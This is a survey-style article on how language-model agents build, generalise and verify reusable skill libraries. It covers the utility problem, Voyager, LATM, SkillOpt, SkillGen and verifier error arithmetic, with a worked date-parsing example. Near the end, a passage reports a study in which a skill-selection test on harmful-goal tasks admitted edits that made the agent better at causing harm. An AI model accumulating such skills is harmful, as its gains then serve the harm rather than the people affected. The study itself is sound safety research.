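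The saving *s* may be negative, in which case a skill is worth using only if it improves results. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) traces the extra cost of some skills to text that is always in the context and to additional steps that the skills induce, such as further exploration and checking. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) suggests that length is not the main expense. On APEX-Agents, tasks in which Mak and colleagues' agents called their saved programs took on average 63,000 more tokens than the same tasks with the shell alone, for practically the same score. In *Teaching the Harness*, the student's runs cost $0.562 without skills, $0.739 with untailored skills and $0.812 with tailored ones. The teacher cost another $0.459 for the untailored skills and $1.245 for the tailored ones.

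Prompt caching also changes these figures. If the provider charges a tenth of the price for each repeat, a 100-token description costs the equivalent of 100 + 19 × 10 = 290 full-price tokens over 20 calls. The example skill then costs 50 more tokens per task than it saves, unless the 8,000 tokens it saves would also have been resent in later calls. A fair calculation has to price the description and the saved tokens in the same way.

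### The utility problem

Researchers met this trade-off in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a planning program that searched for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. After working on a problem, PRODIGY could store control rules, which made it prefer or reject certain choices in later searches. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) wrote in *Acquiring effective search control rules* that such rules help only if applying them saves more time in total than is spent testing whether they apply. The learned rules sometimes failed this condition and made the planner slower, which Steven Minton named the utility problem.

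Francis and Ram, in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, explain how it arises. Let *C* be the number of states the planner visits without rules and *C*′ the number it visits with them. Let *R* be the cost of looking up the possible actions in one state, and *M* the cost of comparing that state with all the stored rules. The rules save (*C* − *C*′)*R* and cost *C*′*M*. They slow the planner down when

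C′M > (C − C′)R

Rules can't save more work than the original search took, but *M* grows with every rule. If rules cut a search from 1,000 states to 50 and *R* is 1, they save 950 units of work. The planner has to do the matching 50 times, so the rules reduce total work only while *M* is below 19.

Case-based reasoning looks up a similar past solution and adapts it. It does this lookup once per problem, so with the same numbers the lookup could take up to 950 units of work without outweighing the savings. Skill descriptions in an agent's context are more like control rules, because the model processes them at every call, although caching reduces the repeated work.

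To remedy this, PRODIGY estimated the time needed to match each rule, the time saved by applying it and how often it applied, and ignored the rule once its utility became negative, according to Holder (1990), *The General Utility Problem in Machine Learning*. This utility has the same form as the expression *pqs* − *d*. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, which covers Minton's 1988 book on the system, reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20 per cent of the rules it generated. With them it solved problems two to three times faster, close to its speed with hand-written rules.

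PRODIGY's accounts could still mislead, because it estimated a rule's saving from a single example and ignored how rules affect one another. Gratch and DeJong (1992) point out in *COMPOSER* that the resulting planner could be up to ten times slower than the original. Skills raise the same problem, since two that help separately may interfere when the agent loads both. Gratch and DeJong's system, COMPOSER, added one rule at a time, and only after testing it on enough problems to establish, at a set level of confidence, that it helped alongside the rules already in use. COMPOSER outperformed the four alternatives in all three test domains, in one of them by adopting no rules.

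## How agents turn experience into skills

PRODIGY and COMPOSER learned their control rules from planning problems they had worked on. A language model agent builds a skill library similarly, by turning the record of a finished task into a procedure for later tasks. The agent, or another model that reads its transcript, has to decide when to write a skill, which evidence to use, what to generalise and how to store the result.

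### From one solution to a general procedure

The end of a task is a natural time to write a skill. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) describes an agent that writes one either then or after each subgoal, and that can return nothing if the work contained nothing of substance. Other systems wait for the user's approval, as CASCADE does, or for a failure, several similar requests or a gap in the library. For the supplier's dates, the end of the first session is a good time because another file will arrive next week. If the file were a one-off, writing the skill would use more tokens than it saved.

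The main evidence is the transcript, which contains far more than the solution. In *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026), a model reduces each finished task to its objective, the facts the agent verified, the outcome and the point where the task failed or recovered. The system then stores the trigger conditions, the failure pattern and the action that led to recovery. For the first supplier file, the useful facts would be that a row with 17/04/2026 showed that the day comes before the month, and that a blank cell crashed the first script.

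A written office procedure is often a poor substitute for such a record. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval. An agent may be unsure whether an expense of exactly $250 counts, and the rule does not specify where to find the manager's ID or which software interface to call. A developer usually has to add these details by hand. An agent that has completed the task once has already found at least some of them.

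The next step is to generalise. At the end of the first session, the agent has a script that works for exactly one file:

```python
from datetime import datetime
from openpyxl import load_workbook

book = load_workbook("deliveries_week_16.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
for row in range(2, sheet.max_row + 1):
    cell = sheet.cell(row, 4)
    if cell.value:                    # a blank cell crashed the first version
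        cell.value = datetime.strptime(cell.value, "%d/%m/%Y")
book.save("deliveries_week_16_clean.xlsx")
```

The skill needs a version that works for other files too:

```python
def fix_dates(path, columns, day_first):
    """Turn text dates into real dates. Return the cells that failed."""
    pattern = "%d/%m/%Y" if day_first else "%m/%d/%Y"
    book = load_workbook(path)
    sheet = book.active
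    failed = []
    for column in columns:
        for row in range(2, sheet.max_row + 1):
            cell = sheet.cell(row, column)
            if not isinstance(cell.value, str):
                continue              # blank, or already a date
            try:
                cell.value = datetime.strptime(cell.value, pattern)
            except ValueError:
                failed.append(cell.coordinate)
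    book.save(path.replace(".xlsx", "_clean.xlsx"))
    return failed
```

The second script replaces three constants from the first with parameters for the file name, the column number and the order of day and month. The function also returns a list of the cells it could not convert, because a later file may contain dates that the first file did not. The skill's description covers when to use it, and its instructions cover how to find the order of day and month.

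An agent writing a skill can easily generalise too little or too much. *MIND-Skill* (2026) describes a prompt that makes the skill-writing model sort every candidate statement into three groups. The model keeps conventions that hold across tasks but are hard to guess without trying, such as requesting further pages of results until one comes back empty. It drops statements that the task description already implies, and details that only the solved example could reveal, such as a hard-coded threshold.

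By this standard, the skill should not include the detail that the dates are in column 4. Whether to include this supplier's day-first date format is harder to decide. It could mislead the agent on another supplier's file, but it would save work on this supplier's file every week, so the agent should store it with the supplier's name attached.

Finally, the agent has to choose a form for the skill. A program packs many steps into one call, but it may break when its environment changes. Plain-language instructions let the model adapt the method, but the model may misread them. The date skill combines a program with instructions.

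### Voyager

The best-known early system to work this way is Voyager, which plays Minecraft, a game without a fixed goal in which players gather materials and craft increasingly advanced tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built it on a frozen GPT-4. The agent repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task. Its prompt lists the character's possessions and surroundings and the tasks it has completed or failed. The prompt also sets the overall goal of "discovering as many diverse things as possible" and asks for a task that is not too hard.
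2. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task. The prompt includes the five most relevant skills from the library and asks for a generic function that later programs can reuse.
3. Voyager runs the program, and GPT-4 corrects it using messages from the game and errors from the code interpreter. In one case, the program tried to craft an "acacia axe", an item that does not exist, and GPT-4 changed it to a wooden axe.
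4. A separate GPT-4 instance checks whether the program has achieved the task and, if not, suggests what to change. A successful program enters the library. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

GPT-3.5 writes a description of each program that Voyager stores. Voyager indexes the program by the description's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that it can later find skills whose descriptions resemble a new problem.

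The researchers measured progress in prompting iterations, the rounds in which GPT-4 writes or corrects a program. Within 160 iterations, Voyager discovered 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the rival agents. They also removed its components one at a time. Random tasks in place of proposed ones cut the number of items by 93 per cent, and removing the self-check cut it by 73 per cent. Without the skill library, progress levelled off in the later stages. The table gives the average number of iterations for each goal, over three runs:

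| Goal | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 | 7 |
| Stone tool | 11 | 9 |
| Iron tool | 21 | 29 |
| Diamond tool | 102 (1 run of 3) | Never reached |
| Diamond pickaxe, new world | 19 | 36 (2 runs of 3) |
| Golden sword, new world | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket, new world | 21 | 27 |
| Compass, new world | 18 | 26 |

Voyager's skill library made little difference to the first two goals. For the last four, the researchers moved the agent to a new world with no possessions, and the library saved about a third of the iterations, although averages over three runs are rough. Voyager's best-known result is that it reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than earlier methods. That figure comes from a comparison with AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that needed 92 iterations. Voyager needed only 7 without its library, so the library does not explain that speed.

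Wang, Xie and colleagues also gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT. In the new world, AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts without the library and succeeded in four of 12 with it, an early sign that one agent's skills can help another.

### Expensive tool makers and cheap tool users

Voyager relied on GPT-4 both to write skills and to use them. In the same month, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) divided the work between two models in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*. In their method, LATM, GPT-4 makes a tool once for each type of question, and the much cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo uses it.

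GPT-4 first writes a Python function that solves three example questions. It then translates three more questions into calls to the function and runs them as tests. If the tests pass, it packages the function with the translated questions, which show the cheaper model how to turn a question into a call.

A third model, the dispatcher, determines when to make a tool. It compares each question with the existing tools. If none fits, a powerful model or a person answers the question, and the system collects such questions until it has enough to make a new tool. In tests with mixed questions, the dispatcher made the right choice about 95 per cent of the time.

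The researchers compared the models on 240 questions of each type. Without tools, the models wrote out their reasoning step by step for the first four types in the table and answered the last two directly. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Type of question | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects from clues | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
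| Tracking shuffled objects | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Closing open brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Chinese remainder theorem | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Finding a meeting time | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

If a GPT-4 call costs *C* and a GPT-3.5 call costs *c*, answering *n* questions with GPT-4 alone costs *nC*. With LATM, it costs *nc* plus a one-off cost for making the tool. At the time, *C* was more than 15 times *c*. The method suits these types of question well because an exact algorithm can solve each one once a model has translated it correctly.

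Only the stronger model could reliably make tools for some types of task. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to make a valid tool in all five trials on three of the six types, mainly because its functions were too narrow and might work only on the examples it had seen. GPT-4 succeeded in three or four of the five trials on the same types. GPT-3.5 Turbo also benefited more from a tool than from GPT-4's reasoning. When Cai and colleagues gave it a sample of that reasoning instead of a tool, it solved only 36.8 per cent of the ordering questions.

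Few researchers followed up on these ideas at first. The 124 papers Li surveys include two from 2023, none from 2024, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. Other early systems also had GPT-4 write tools. One was CRAFT, which collects GPT-4's solutions and abstracts them into a searchable set of code snippets, according to *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), a broader survey.

*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) applies much the same method to alarms in an industrial system. An agent carries out each step of a written procedure, a model writes a tool from the record of that work, and a repair loop corrects the tool against cases with known answers. The earlier agent wrote new code for each step over 10 to 20 model turns, whereas the new one calls the tool once and writes code only if the tool fails. This cut the median response time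 by 42 per cent and enabled a redesign that cut it by a further 62 per cent. Error rates fell by up to 53 per cent.

### Programs learned from web tasks

Minecraft and LATM's puzzles give a model clear feedback, but an agent using a website usually has no correct answer to compare its own with. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for such tasks called Agent Skill Induction. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. If so, the system deletes the steps that caused errors and shortens the agent's notes from about 88 to 13 tokens per step. A model then rewrites the remaining clicks and keystrokes as functions.

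In one task, the agent clicked on "Marketing" and then "All Reviews", typed "satisfied" into a search box and clicked on "Search". The first two clicks became the function open_marketing_reviews, which has no parameters because the menu names do not change. The other two steps became search_reviews, which takes the search term, the box and the button as parameters. The functions enter the library only if the agent can use them to solve the task again.

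The researchers tested the system on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. The agent completed 32.7 per cent of the tasks without skills, 36.3 per cent with Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method that stores skills as text, and 40.4 per cent with the new functions. The new functions therefore improved on the two alternatives by 7.7 and 4.1 percentage points, which the paper's abstract gives as relative gains of 23.5 and 11.3 per cent.

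It is less clear how much the agent gained from being able to call the new functions rather than only read them as text. On the shopping site, it completed 40.1 per cent of the tasks when it could call them and 39.0 per cent when it could only read them. Agent Workflow Memory, which does not test its skills, reached 34.8 per cent on that site, so the quality of the stored skills seems to have mattered more than whether the agent could run them.

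Functions have a clearer advantage in long, repetitive tasks. On a set of such tasks that the researchers wrote, the agent completed an average of 80 per cent of the checkpoints with functions, 59 per cent with text skills and 41 per cent without skills. To change two addresses on the shopping site, it needed 4 steps with functions and 27 with text skills. Without skills, it reached the 50-step limit before finishing.

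The functions also transferred to some real websites. A product search function learned on the simulated shop worked on Target's site, but a sorting function failed because it selected an option from a drop-down menu and Target uses a sidebar.

### Practising on self-chosen tasks

Agent Skill Induction learns only from the tasks that users bring. Voyager chose its own tasks, and *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to teach an agent to use SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. In each round, one agent reads the library and the record of past failures, looks for a gap and proposes a task to fill it. For example, the library already contained several ways to estimate traffic flows from roadside counters, but they all took the counters' positions as given, so the next task was to find the best positions.

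A second agent attempts the task, and a third checks the result and can send it back up to twice. The system then updates a similar skill if one exists and otherwise creates a new one. It also keeps a set of linked pages with facts about the simulator. In about 80 hours, with Claude Opus 5 as the main model, the library grew from 5 skills and 10 pages to 150 skills and 153 pages.

The researchers then froze the library and gave it to three other models. As in LATM, the models that used the skills had not written them. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, Qwen3.7-Max solved 13 in plain Claude Code and 23 with SimSkill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved from 34 to 38, and from 19 to 27 on a harder benchmark of the same size. With SimSkill, GLM-5.2 solved one task fewer on the first benchmark and the same number on the second.

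Some of Qwen's gain came from SimSkill's checking and retrying rather than from its library. On the first benchmark, the researchers compared versions with different parts of the memory, and these were the numbers of tasks solved out of 40:

| Version | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Claude Code | 34 | 13 |
| SimSkill without stored memory | 34 | 16 |
| With knowledge pages only | 35 | 19 |
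| With skills only | 37 | 20 |
| With both | 38 | 23 |

Skills alone added three or four successful tasks, and the pages added one to three. The median cost per task rose from $0.49 to $0.78 for DeepSeek and from $1.03 to $1.84 for Qwen, but fell by about 31 per cent for GLM. Claude Opus 5 reran the simulations and judged the results in separate sessions, and may have favoured methods it had written itself.

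### Distilling many attempts

A skill based on a single successful run may preserve accidents of that run. In *SkillX*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore let the model GLM-4.6 attempt each training task several times. From the successful attempts, a model extracts skills at three levels:

- A planning skill lists the main steps in order, without the dead ends. For the supplier's dates, these would be to find the columns, determine the order of day and month, convert the cells and report failures.
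- A functional skill gives the sequence of tool calls for one of these steps, such as the conversion, together with its inputs and outputs.
- An atomic skill adds practical notes about a single tool, such as typical arguments and common errors. For the date script, it could record that the spreadsheet library returns nothing for a blank cell.

The system merges similar skills and rejects any that refer to nonexistent tools or parameters. It also looks for tools that the agent has never used or often misuses, lets the agent practise with them and turns the results into new training tasks.

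The researchers tested the library on function calling (BFCL-v3), on tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld) and on simulated customer service (τ²-Bench). The table shows average scores without and with the library:

| Model | BFCL-v3 | AppWorld | τ²-Bench, retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53.7 → 63.7 | 27.7 → 35.1 | 53.8 → 66.9 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 65.2 → 66.8 | 46.9 → 56.4 | 75.6 → 78.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 76.7 → 79.5 | 60.3 → 64.9 | 76.3 → 82.5 |

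Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three, gained most on two of the benchmarks, and GLM-4.6 gained from a library drawn from its own attempts. The advantage over simpler libraries was sometimes small, as with Qwen3-32B on AppWorld, where Agent Workflow Memory reached 34.5. The researchers describe stopping refinement once performance on test tasks no longer improves. If they used the benchmark tasks for this, the scores are somewhat too high.

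*From Atomic Actions to Standard Operating Procedures* (Ding et al., 2026) presents EvoSOP, which turns multi-step procedures from earlier runs into new tools the agent can call. For example, if an agent always reads a column of dates, checks whether the day or month comes first and converts the cells, one tool could do all three. The system then merges overlapping tools, evaluates them and removes weak ones. The researchers report higher success rates with fewer rounds of interaction. Agent Skill Induction also turns sequences of actions into calls, but EvoSOP keeps revising the whole set of tools afterwards.

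### Learning from failures

SkillX extracts skills only from successful attempts, and Agent Skill Induction deletes the steps that went wrong. Failed attempts can also be useful. In one round, SimSkill tried to simulate a bicycle-sharing scheme, assuming that the simulator SUMO lacked the necessary functions. The checking agent rejected all three attempts because each wrongly concluded that SUMO could not do something. SimSkill created no skill, but it wrote a page on what SUMO can do by itself and what needs extra code, and corrected two older pages. It also concluded that SUMO may support a function even if the agent's memory doesn't mention it. This lesson was lost when the session ended, because SimSkill cannot yet edit its own working rules.

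A failure can also lead directly to a skill. In *EvoMCP* (2026), a teacher model attempts a task, and a verifier checks the result. If the teacher caused the failure, the system looks for a stored recovery skill that fits and writes a new one if it finds none. The teacher then retries the same task in a fresh session, so the outcome shows whether the skill was enough.

Comparing a failure with a success can reveal which decision made the difference. In *SkillForge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a larger model writes skills this way whenever both kinds of attempt are available. If it has only successes, it extracts what worked, and if it has only failures, it writes corrective advice. Without these separate methods, a Qwen3-4B agent's success rate fell from 87.9 to 82.1 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 44.6 to 36.9 per cent on AppWorld.

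### Training models to write and use skills

SkillForge also trains the agent, whereas the models that use skills in Voyager, SimSkill and SkillX are frozen. It uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at the same task. Training makes the choices in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse ones less likely. If attempt *i* earns reward Rᵢ, the group's average is R̄ and its standard deviation is σ, the attempt's advantage is

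Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure has about −0.6.

As in the Agent Skills format, the SkillForge agent at first sees only a short summary of each relevant skill. To open one, it writes a marker with the skill's name. These markers are part of the text that GRPO reinforces, so the agent learns when to open which skill as well as how to act. They also produce a record of how often each skill precedes a success. For a skill with *n* uses and a recent success rate *p*, the system calculates

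(1 − p) · (1 − 0.5^(n/h))

where *h* is the number of uses at which the second factor reaches one half. A skill that succeeds 30 per cent of the time scores 0.35 after *h* uses and 0.61 after 3*h*. A language model reviews the highest scorers first and rewrites them if necessary.

With Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, GRPO alone reached 77.6 per cent. SkillRL, an earlier method that adds skills without checking them again, reached 89.9 per cent, and SkillForge reached 93.6 per cent. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the three methods scored 66.1, 72.7 and 83.0 per cent in the same order.

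In *Skill-R1*, Vishe, Surana and colleagues (2026) train the model that writes the skills and leave the one that uses them frozen. Qwen3-4B writes a skill for a question, GPT-4o-mini attempts the question several times with it, and a verifier scores the attempts. Qwen then revises the skill in light of the scores. An attempt's advantage is how far it beats the average of its own round, plus a weight λ times the improvement over the previous round's average:

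A = (r − r̄ₜ) + λ(r̄ₜ − r̄ₜ₋₁)

All attempts in a round use the same skill, so their first terms add up to zero. In an unclipped update, Qwen therefore learns only from the second term, which shows whether the revision helped.

On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require research and tool use, GPT-4o-mini scored 6.1 per cent without skills, 30.9 per cent with skills revised by an untrained Qwen and 41.8 per cent with skills revised by the trained one. Most of the gain came without training Qwen. Qwen also sees scored attempts at a question before revising the skill for that question, so the result is weak evidence that a stored skill would help with new questions.

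SAGE, a reinforcement learning system from 2025, builds a library of functions instead. Li records that it stores skills in Python and checks them by the reward from the environment. The other trained systems differ in what they put into the weights:

| System | Model that training changes | Learned in the weights | Kept as text outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillForge | The agent | How to act, and when to open which skill | The skills, written by Qwen3-Max |
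| Skill-R1 | The skill writer | How to revise a skill from scored attempts | The current skill, which the frozen agent reads |
| EvoMCP | A student model | How to act, from the teacher's verified runs | The teacher's recovery skills |

With SkillForge's skill library, a Qwen3-4B agent scored 87.9 per cent on ALFWorld and 44.6 per cent on AppWorld. Trained without the library, it scored 79.3 and 34.5 per cent. With the library but without explicit calls, it scored 77.9 and 33.3 per cent, slightly worse than with no library. The agent therefore benefited from stored skills only when it could also learn when to open them. That ability is in the weights, so moving the skill files to a new model would not transfer it.

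## Testing a skill before it is stored

Knowing when to open a skill helps an agent only if the stored skills are good, so many systems test each candidate skill before storing it.

Testing a skill is harder than checking an answer, because a stored skill has to work on tasks nobody has seen yet. One success is weak evidence that it will. A skill that works on half its tasks passes a single trial half the time, and three trials in a row one time in eight.

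A success also does not show where a skill stops applying. Suppose the agent cleans one supplier's file and stores the rule that the day comes first in a date. The rule works on every later file from that supplier, but on an American supplier's file it turns 03/04 into 3 April instead of 4 March and raises no error. The script reports only impossible dates such as 04/17, so if all the deliveries fell in the first 12 days of a month, it reports nothing.

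### Running the skill

The strongest test is to run the skill and have a program check the result. For fix_dates.py, the agent could run the function on old files with known dates and compare every cell. The outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and anyone can repeat the test. Simulators, such as Minecraft in Voyager or SUMO in SimSkill, allow the same kind of test for actions that would be slow or risky in the real world.

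Such a test can miss problems that appear only in cases it leaves out. Two old files from the same supplier would not expose the problem with American dates. *SkillMentor* (2026) describes a particularly narrow version, in which the agent retries the task it has just failed, this time with the candidate skill available. A skill that contained only the solution to that task would pass.

*Skill Coverage* (2026) measures how much of a skill an agent's runs cover, much as software developers measure how much of a program their tests cover. It extracted 4,283 distinct constraints from the 202 skills in SkillsBench tasks. A language model then labelled which constraints the agent's runs covered, and its labels agreed with a human audit in 318 of 359 sampled cases.

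### Conditions before and after each step

A skill that operates a website may fail at any of a dozen clicks, and testing only the final result does not show which one. *ContractSkill* (Lu, Zuo et al., 2026) converts a skill written by a model into a contract with a goal, preconditions, ordered steps, postconditions, recovery rules and termination checks. Each step names a page element, an action, its arguments and the evidence that should appear afterwards, such as a new page address after a click.

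A program checks this evidence as the agent works. If a step fails, the program returns the step's number, an error code and the relevant part of the record. The code guides the repair. If the named element does not exist, the system replaces the reference to it, and if the page was in the wrong state, the system adds the missing precondition. It accepts a repaired version only if this score rises:

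J(s) = Succ(s) − λ · Cost(s) − γ · Edit(s, s₀)

Succ is the success rate, Cost covers actions and tool calls, and Edit measures how much the skill differs from its first draft s₀. The weights λ and γ favor skills that use few actions and tool calls and need only small repairs.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on VisualWebArena, which has realistic websites, and MiniWoB, which has small artificial web pages. The figures are success rates in per cent:

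| Benchmark and model | No skill | Self-written skill without repair | ContractSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, GLM-4.6V | 12.5 | 9.4 | 28.1 |
| VisualWebArena, Qwen3.5-Plus | 28.1 | 10.9 | 37.5 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.6V | 61.5 | 66.5 | 77.5 |
| MiniWoB, Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.5 | 60.5 | 81.0 |

On the realistic sites, the agent did worse with unrepaired skills than with none, because it committed to a wrong procedure early and stopped exploring. When the model could rewrite a failed skill freely, it reached only 62.0 and 60.5 per cent on MiniWoB, so the gain came mainly from locating the fault and limiting the repair. The VisualWebArena figures are less certain, because 12.5 per cent of the reported 300 evaluations per setting is not a whole number. The percentages were probably calculated from fewer evaluations.

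A postcondition can miss any error that its author did not think of. For example, a check that every cell in the column holds a date still passes after the script has swapped day and month. A check that every date falls in the two weeks before the file arrived would catch most swaps. Lu and colleagues add that such checks work best when success shows up in an address, a form value or the structure of a page, and less well on pages that are visually ambiguous or change constantly.

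### Improvement on other tasks

A program cannot check written advice directly, so a system can only test it by giving it to an agent and seeing whether the agent does better. *SkillOpt* divides the available tasks into training, selection and test sets. An optimiser model studies the agent's attempts at the training tasks and proposes a few edits to the skill, four per step by default. The agent then attempts the selection tasks with the edited skill, and the system keeps the edits only if the score is strictly higher than before. The optimiser sees a list of rejected edits so that it does not propose them again. The system uses the test tasks only to measure the result.

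Averaged over six benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scored 58.8 per cent without a skill and 82.3 per cent with one produced by SkillOpt. Choosing the best rival method for each benchmark gave 76.9 per cent. The finished skills contained only one to four accepted edits. The main ablations remove other parts of the system but keep the selection test, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from that test.

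An edit can also pass the test by luck. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 40 selection tasks, and an edit does not change those odds. If the agent attempts the tasks afresh with each version, the edited skill scores higher about 45 per cent of the time. Each lucky pass raises the score that the next edit has to beat, which limits the problem. A larger selection set or repeated runs would make the test more reliable.

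SkillOpt compares a skill with its previous version. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGen*, compare it with no skill at all. The agent attempts the same *m* tasks with and without the skill, and the system counts two kinds of change. A repair is a task that the agent failed without the skill and solved with it. A regression is a task that the agent solved without the skill and failed with it. The net gain is

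G = repairs − regressions

If a skill repairs 9 of 50 tasks and breaks 4, then G = 5, a gain of 10 percentage points. The system writes several versions, keeps the one with the largest G, and deploys it only if G reaches a minimum set in advance. Otherwise the agent works without a skill. The four broken tasks also show the writer where the skill should not apply.

Ma and colleagues tested SkillGen on new tasks with 80 combinations of model and benchmark. Success rose in 50, stayed the same in 25 and fell in 5. Further revision often made skills worse. After eight rounds, the agent scored on average 3.1 points lower with the latest version of a skill than with no skill, but 8.1 points higher with the best version so far.

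Agents still applied the advice in some accepted skills too broadly on new tasks. Tests of this kind also check only what the score measures. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) ran SkillOpt's selection test on tasks with harmful goals, where completing the goal counted as success. In that setting, an edit that makes the agent better at causing harm can pass the test and become part of the stored skill.

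### A model's opinion, or no test at all

Asking a language model to read the skill takes much less compute than running the agent many times. In *EvoSpatial* (2026), which describes a system for spatial reasoning tasks, a judge model agreed with people on 84 per cent of its verdicts about skills. It accepted 9 per cent of the unsupported uses and repeated its verdict 90 per cent of the time.

In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge and found that it was much better at comparing finished skills than at predicting the effect of a single edit. It scored the finished skills from their text alone, and in 108 of 126 pairs the skill with the higher score also did better on test tasks. For single edits, the correlation between its predictions and the real effects was 0.39 on spreadsheet tasks and about zero on biomedical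 ones. A system that uses the judge to decide on edits one at a time therefore relies on its less accurate predictions.

A judge also struggles to assess solutions to problems it could not solve itself. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) traces the failures of judge-based tests to this limit rather than to general bias. If a model cannot work out whether 03/04 means March or April, it will not notice when a skill misreads the date.

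Some systems store skills without testing their performance, and *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that SkillX is one of them. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) followed an agent without an admission test through five rounds of learning on Terminal-Bench 2. As its library grew, the agent improved at first, then lost most of its gains. Deleting the bad skills afterwards does not fully fix the problem, because the system could see them when it wrote later skills.

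Rewriting skills without feedback damages them. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna rewrite its own skills for up to 30 rounds. The details most worth storing are those the model could not supply without the skill, and the rewrites dropped these far more often than they dropped general advice.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect verifier

A verifier makes two kinds of error: it rejects some good skills and passes some bad ones. Let *g* be the share of candidates that are good, *a* the share of good candidates that pass and *b* the share of bad candidates that pass. The share of good skills in the library is then

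g·a / (g·a + (1 − g)·b)

Suppose 30 per cent of candidates are good and the verifier passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. The result is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 66 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing the verifier, for 100 candidates:

| Verifier | Good skills admitted | Bad skills admitted | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 30% |
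| Passes 90% of good, 20% of bad | 27 | 14 | 66% |
| Passes all good, 20% of bad | 30 | 14 | 68% |
| Passes 90% of good, 5% of bad | 27 | 3.5 | 89% |
| Two independent checks, each 90% and 20% | 24.3 | 2.8 | 90% |

Eliminating false rejections of good skills barely improves the library, but cutting false passes from 20 to 5 per cent raises the share of good skills in it to 89 per cent. False passes matter more here because bad candidates outnumber good ones.

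Two mediocre checks can work as well as one strict check if they make different mistakes. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* combines a check of the skill's format, a comparison of results on held-out tasks with and without the skill, and a language model's review for invented or contradictory advice. Having the same model review a skill twice would help much less, because it tends to repeat its errors.

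Repeated attempts let more bad skills into the library. If a system can submit a bad skill up to five times to a verifier that passes 20 per cent of bad skills, and the errors are independent, the skill has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing. Good skills almost always pass within five attempts, but their share of the library still falls to 39 per cent. A system that rewrites a skill until it passes therefore needs a much stricter verifier, unless each rewrite improves the skill.

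### When no reliable verifier exists

Many office tasks come without a test script, and researchers have tried to build one alongside the skill. In CoEvoSkills, Zhang and colleagues use two sessions of the same model. One session writes the skill and runs it. The other writes small tests, but it sees only the task, the input files and the output, not the skill or the reasoning behind it. This makes the two sessions less likely to share a mistake.

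If the output fails a test, the second session explains why and the first revises the skill. The tests stay the same during this stage. Once the output passes them all, the system runs the skill again in a fresh environment against the benchmark's hidden tests, which return only pass or fail. If the output fails the hidden tests, the second session writes harder tests. The loop allows up to 15 repairs and five rounds with the hidden tests. Tasks needed 2.4 of those rounds on average.

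With Claude Opus 4.6, this procedure raised the pass rate on SkillsBench from 30.6 to 71.1 per cent. The hidden tests give only one bit of feedback at a time, but they are a reliable verifier. Zhang and colleagues also developed each skill on the same task they used to evaluate it. The result shows that a model can repair a skill with very little feedback, but not that an agent can do without a verifier or that the skill works on a different task.

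Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkill*, remove the hidden tests from the learning process. Their system starts with only a task and its environment. It searches documentation, code repositories and web pages for information to put in the skill and for facts to check the result against, such as the known number of rows in a public dataset, the normal range of a statistic or the documented output format of a function. A separate session turns these facts into tests, and the system revises the skill for up to three rounds. The system leaves the benchmark's name out of its searches so that the agent cannot find the answers.

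These home-made tests covered 88.9 per cent of what the hidden tests checked. On SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.6 per cent with OpenSkill, 25.5 per cent without skills and 44.5 per cent with human-written skills. OpenSkill's score is well below the 71.1 per cent of CoEvoSkills. The difference suggests that even a pass-or-fail signal from a reliable verifier helps a lot, although the two studies differ in other ways and their scores without skills are five points apart. OpenSkill also depends on public facts, and no website records how a particular supplier writes dates. The agent could still test the result against something it did not produce, such as the delivery days in the firm's calendar.

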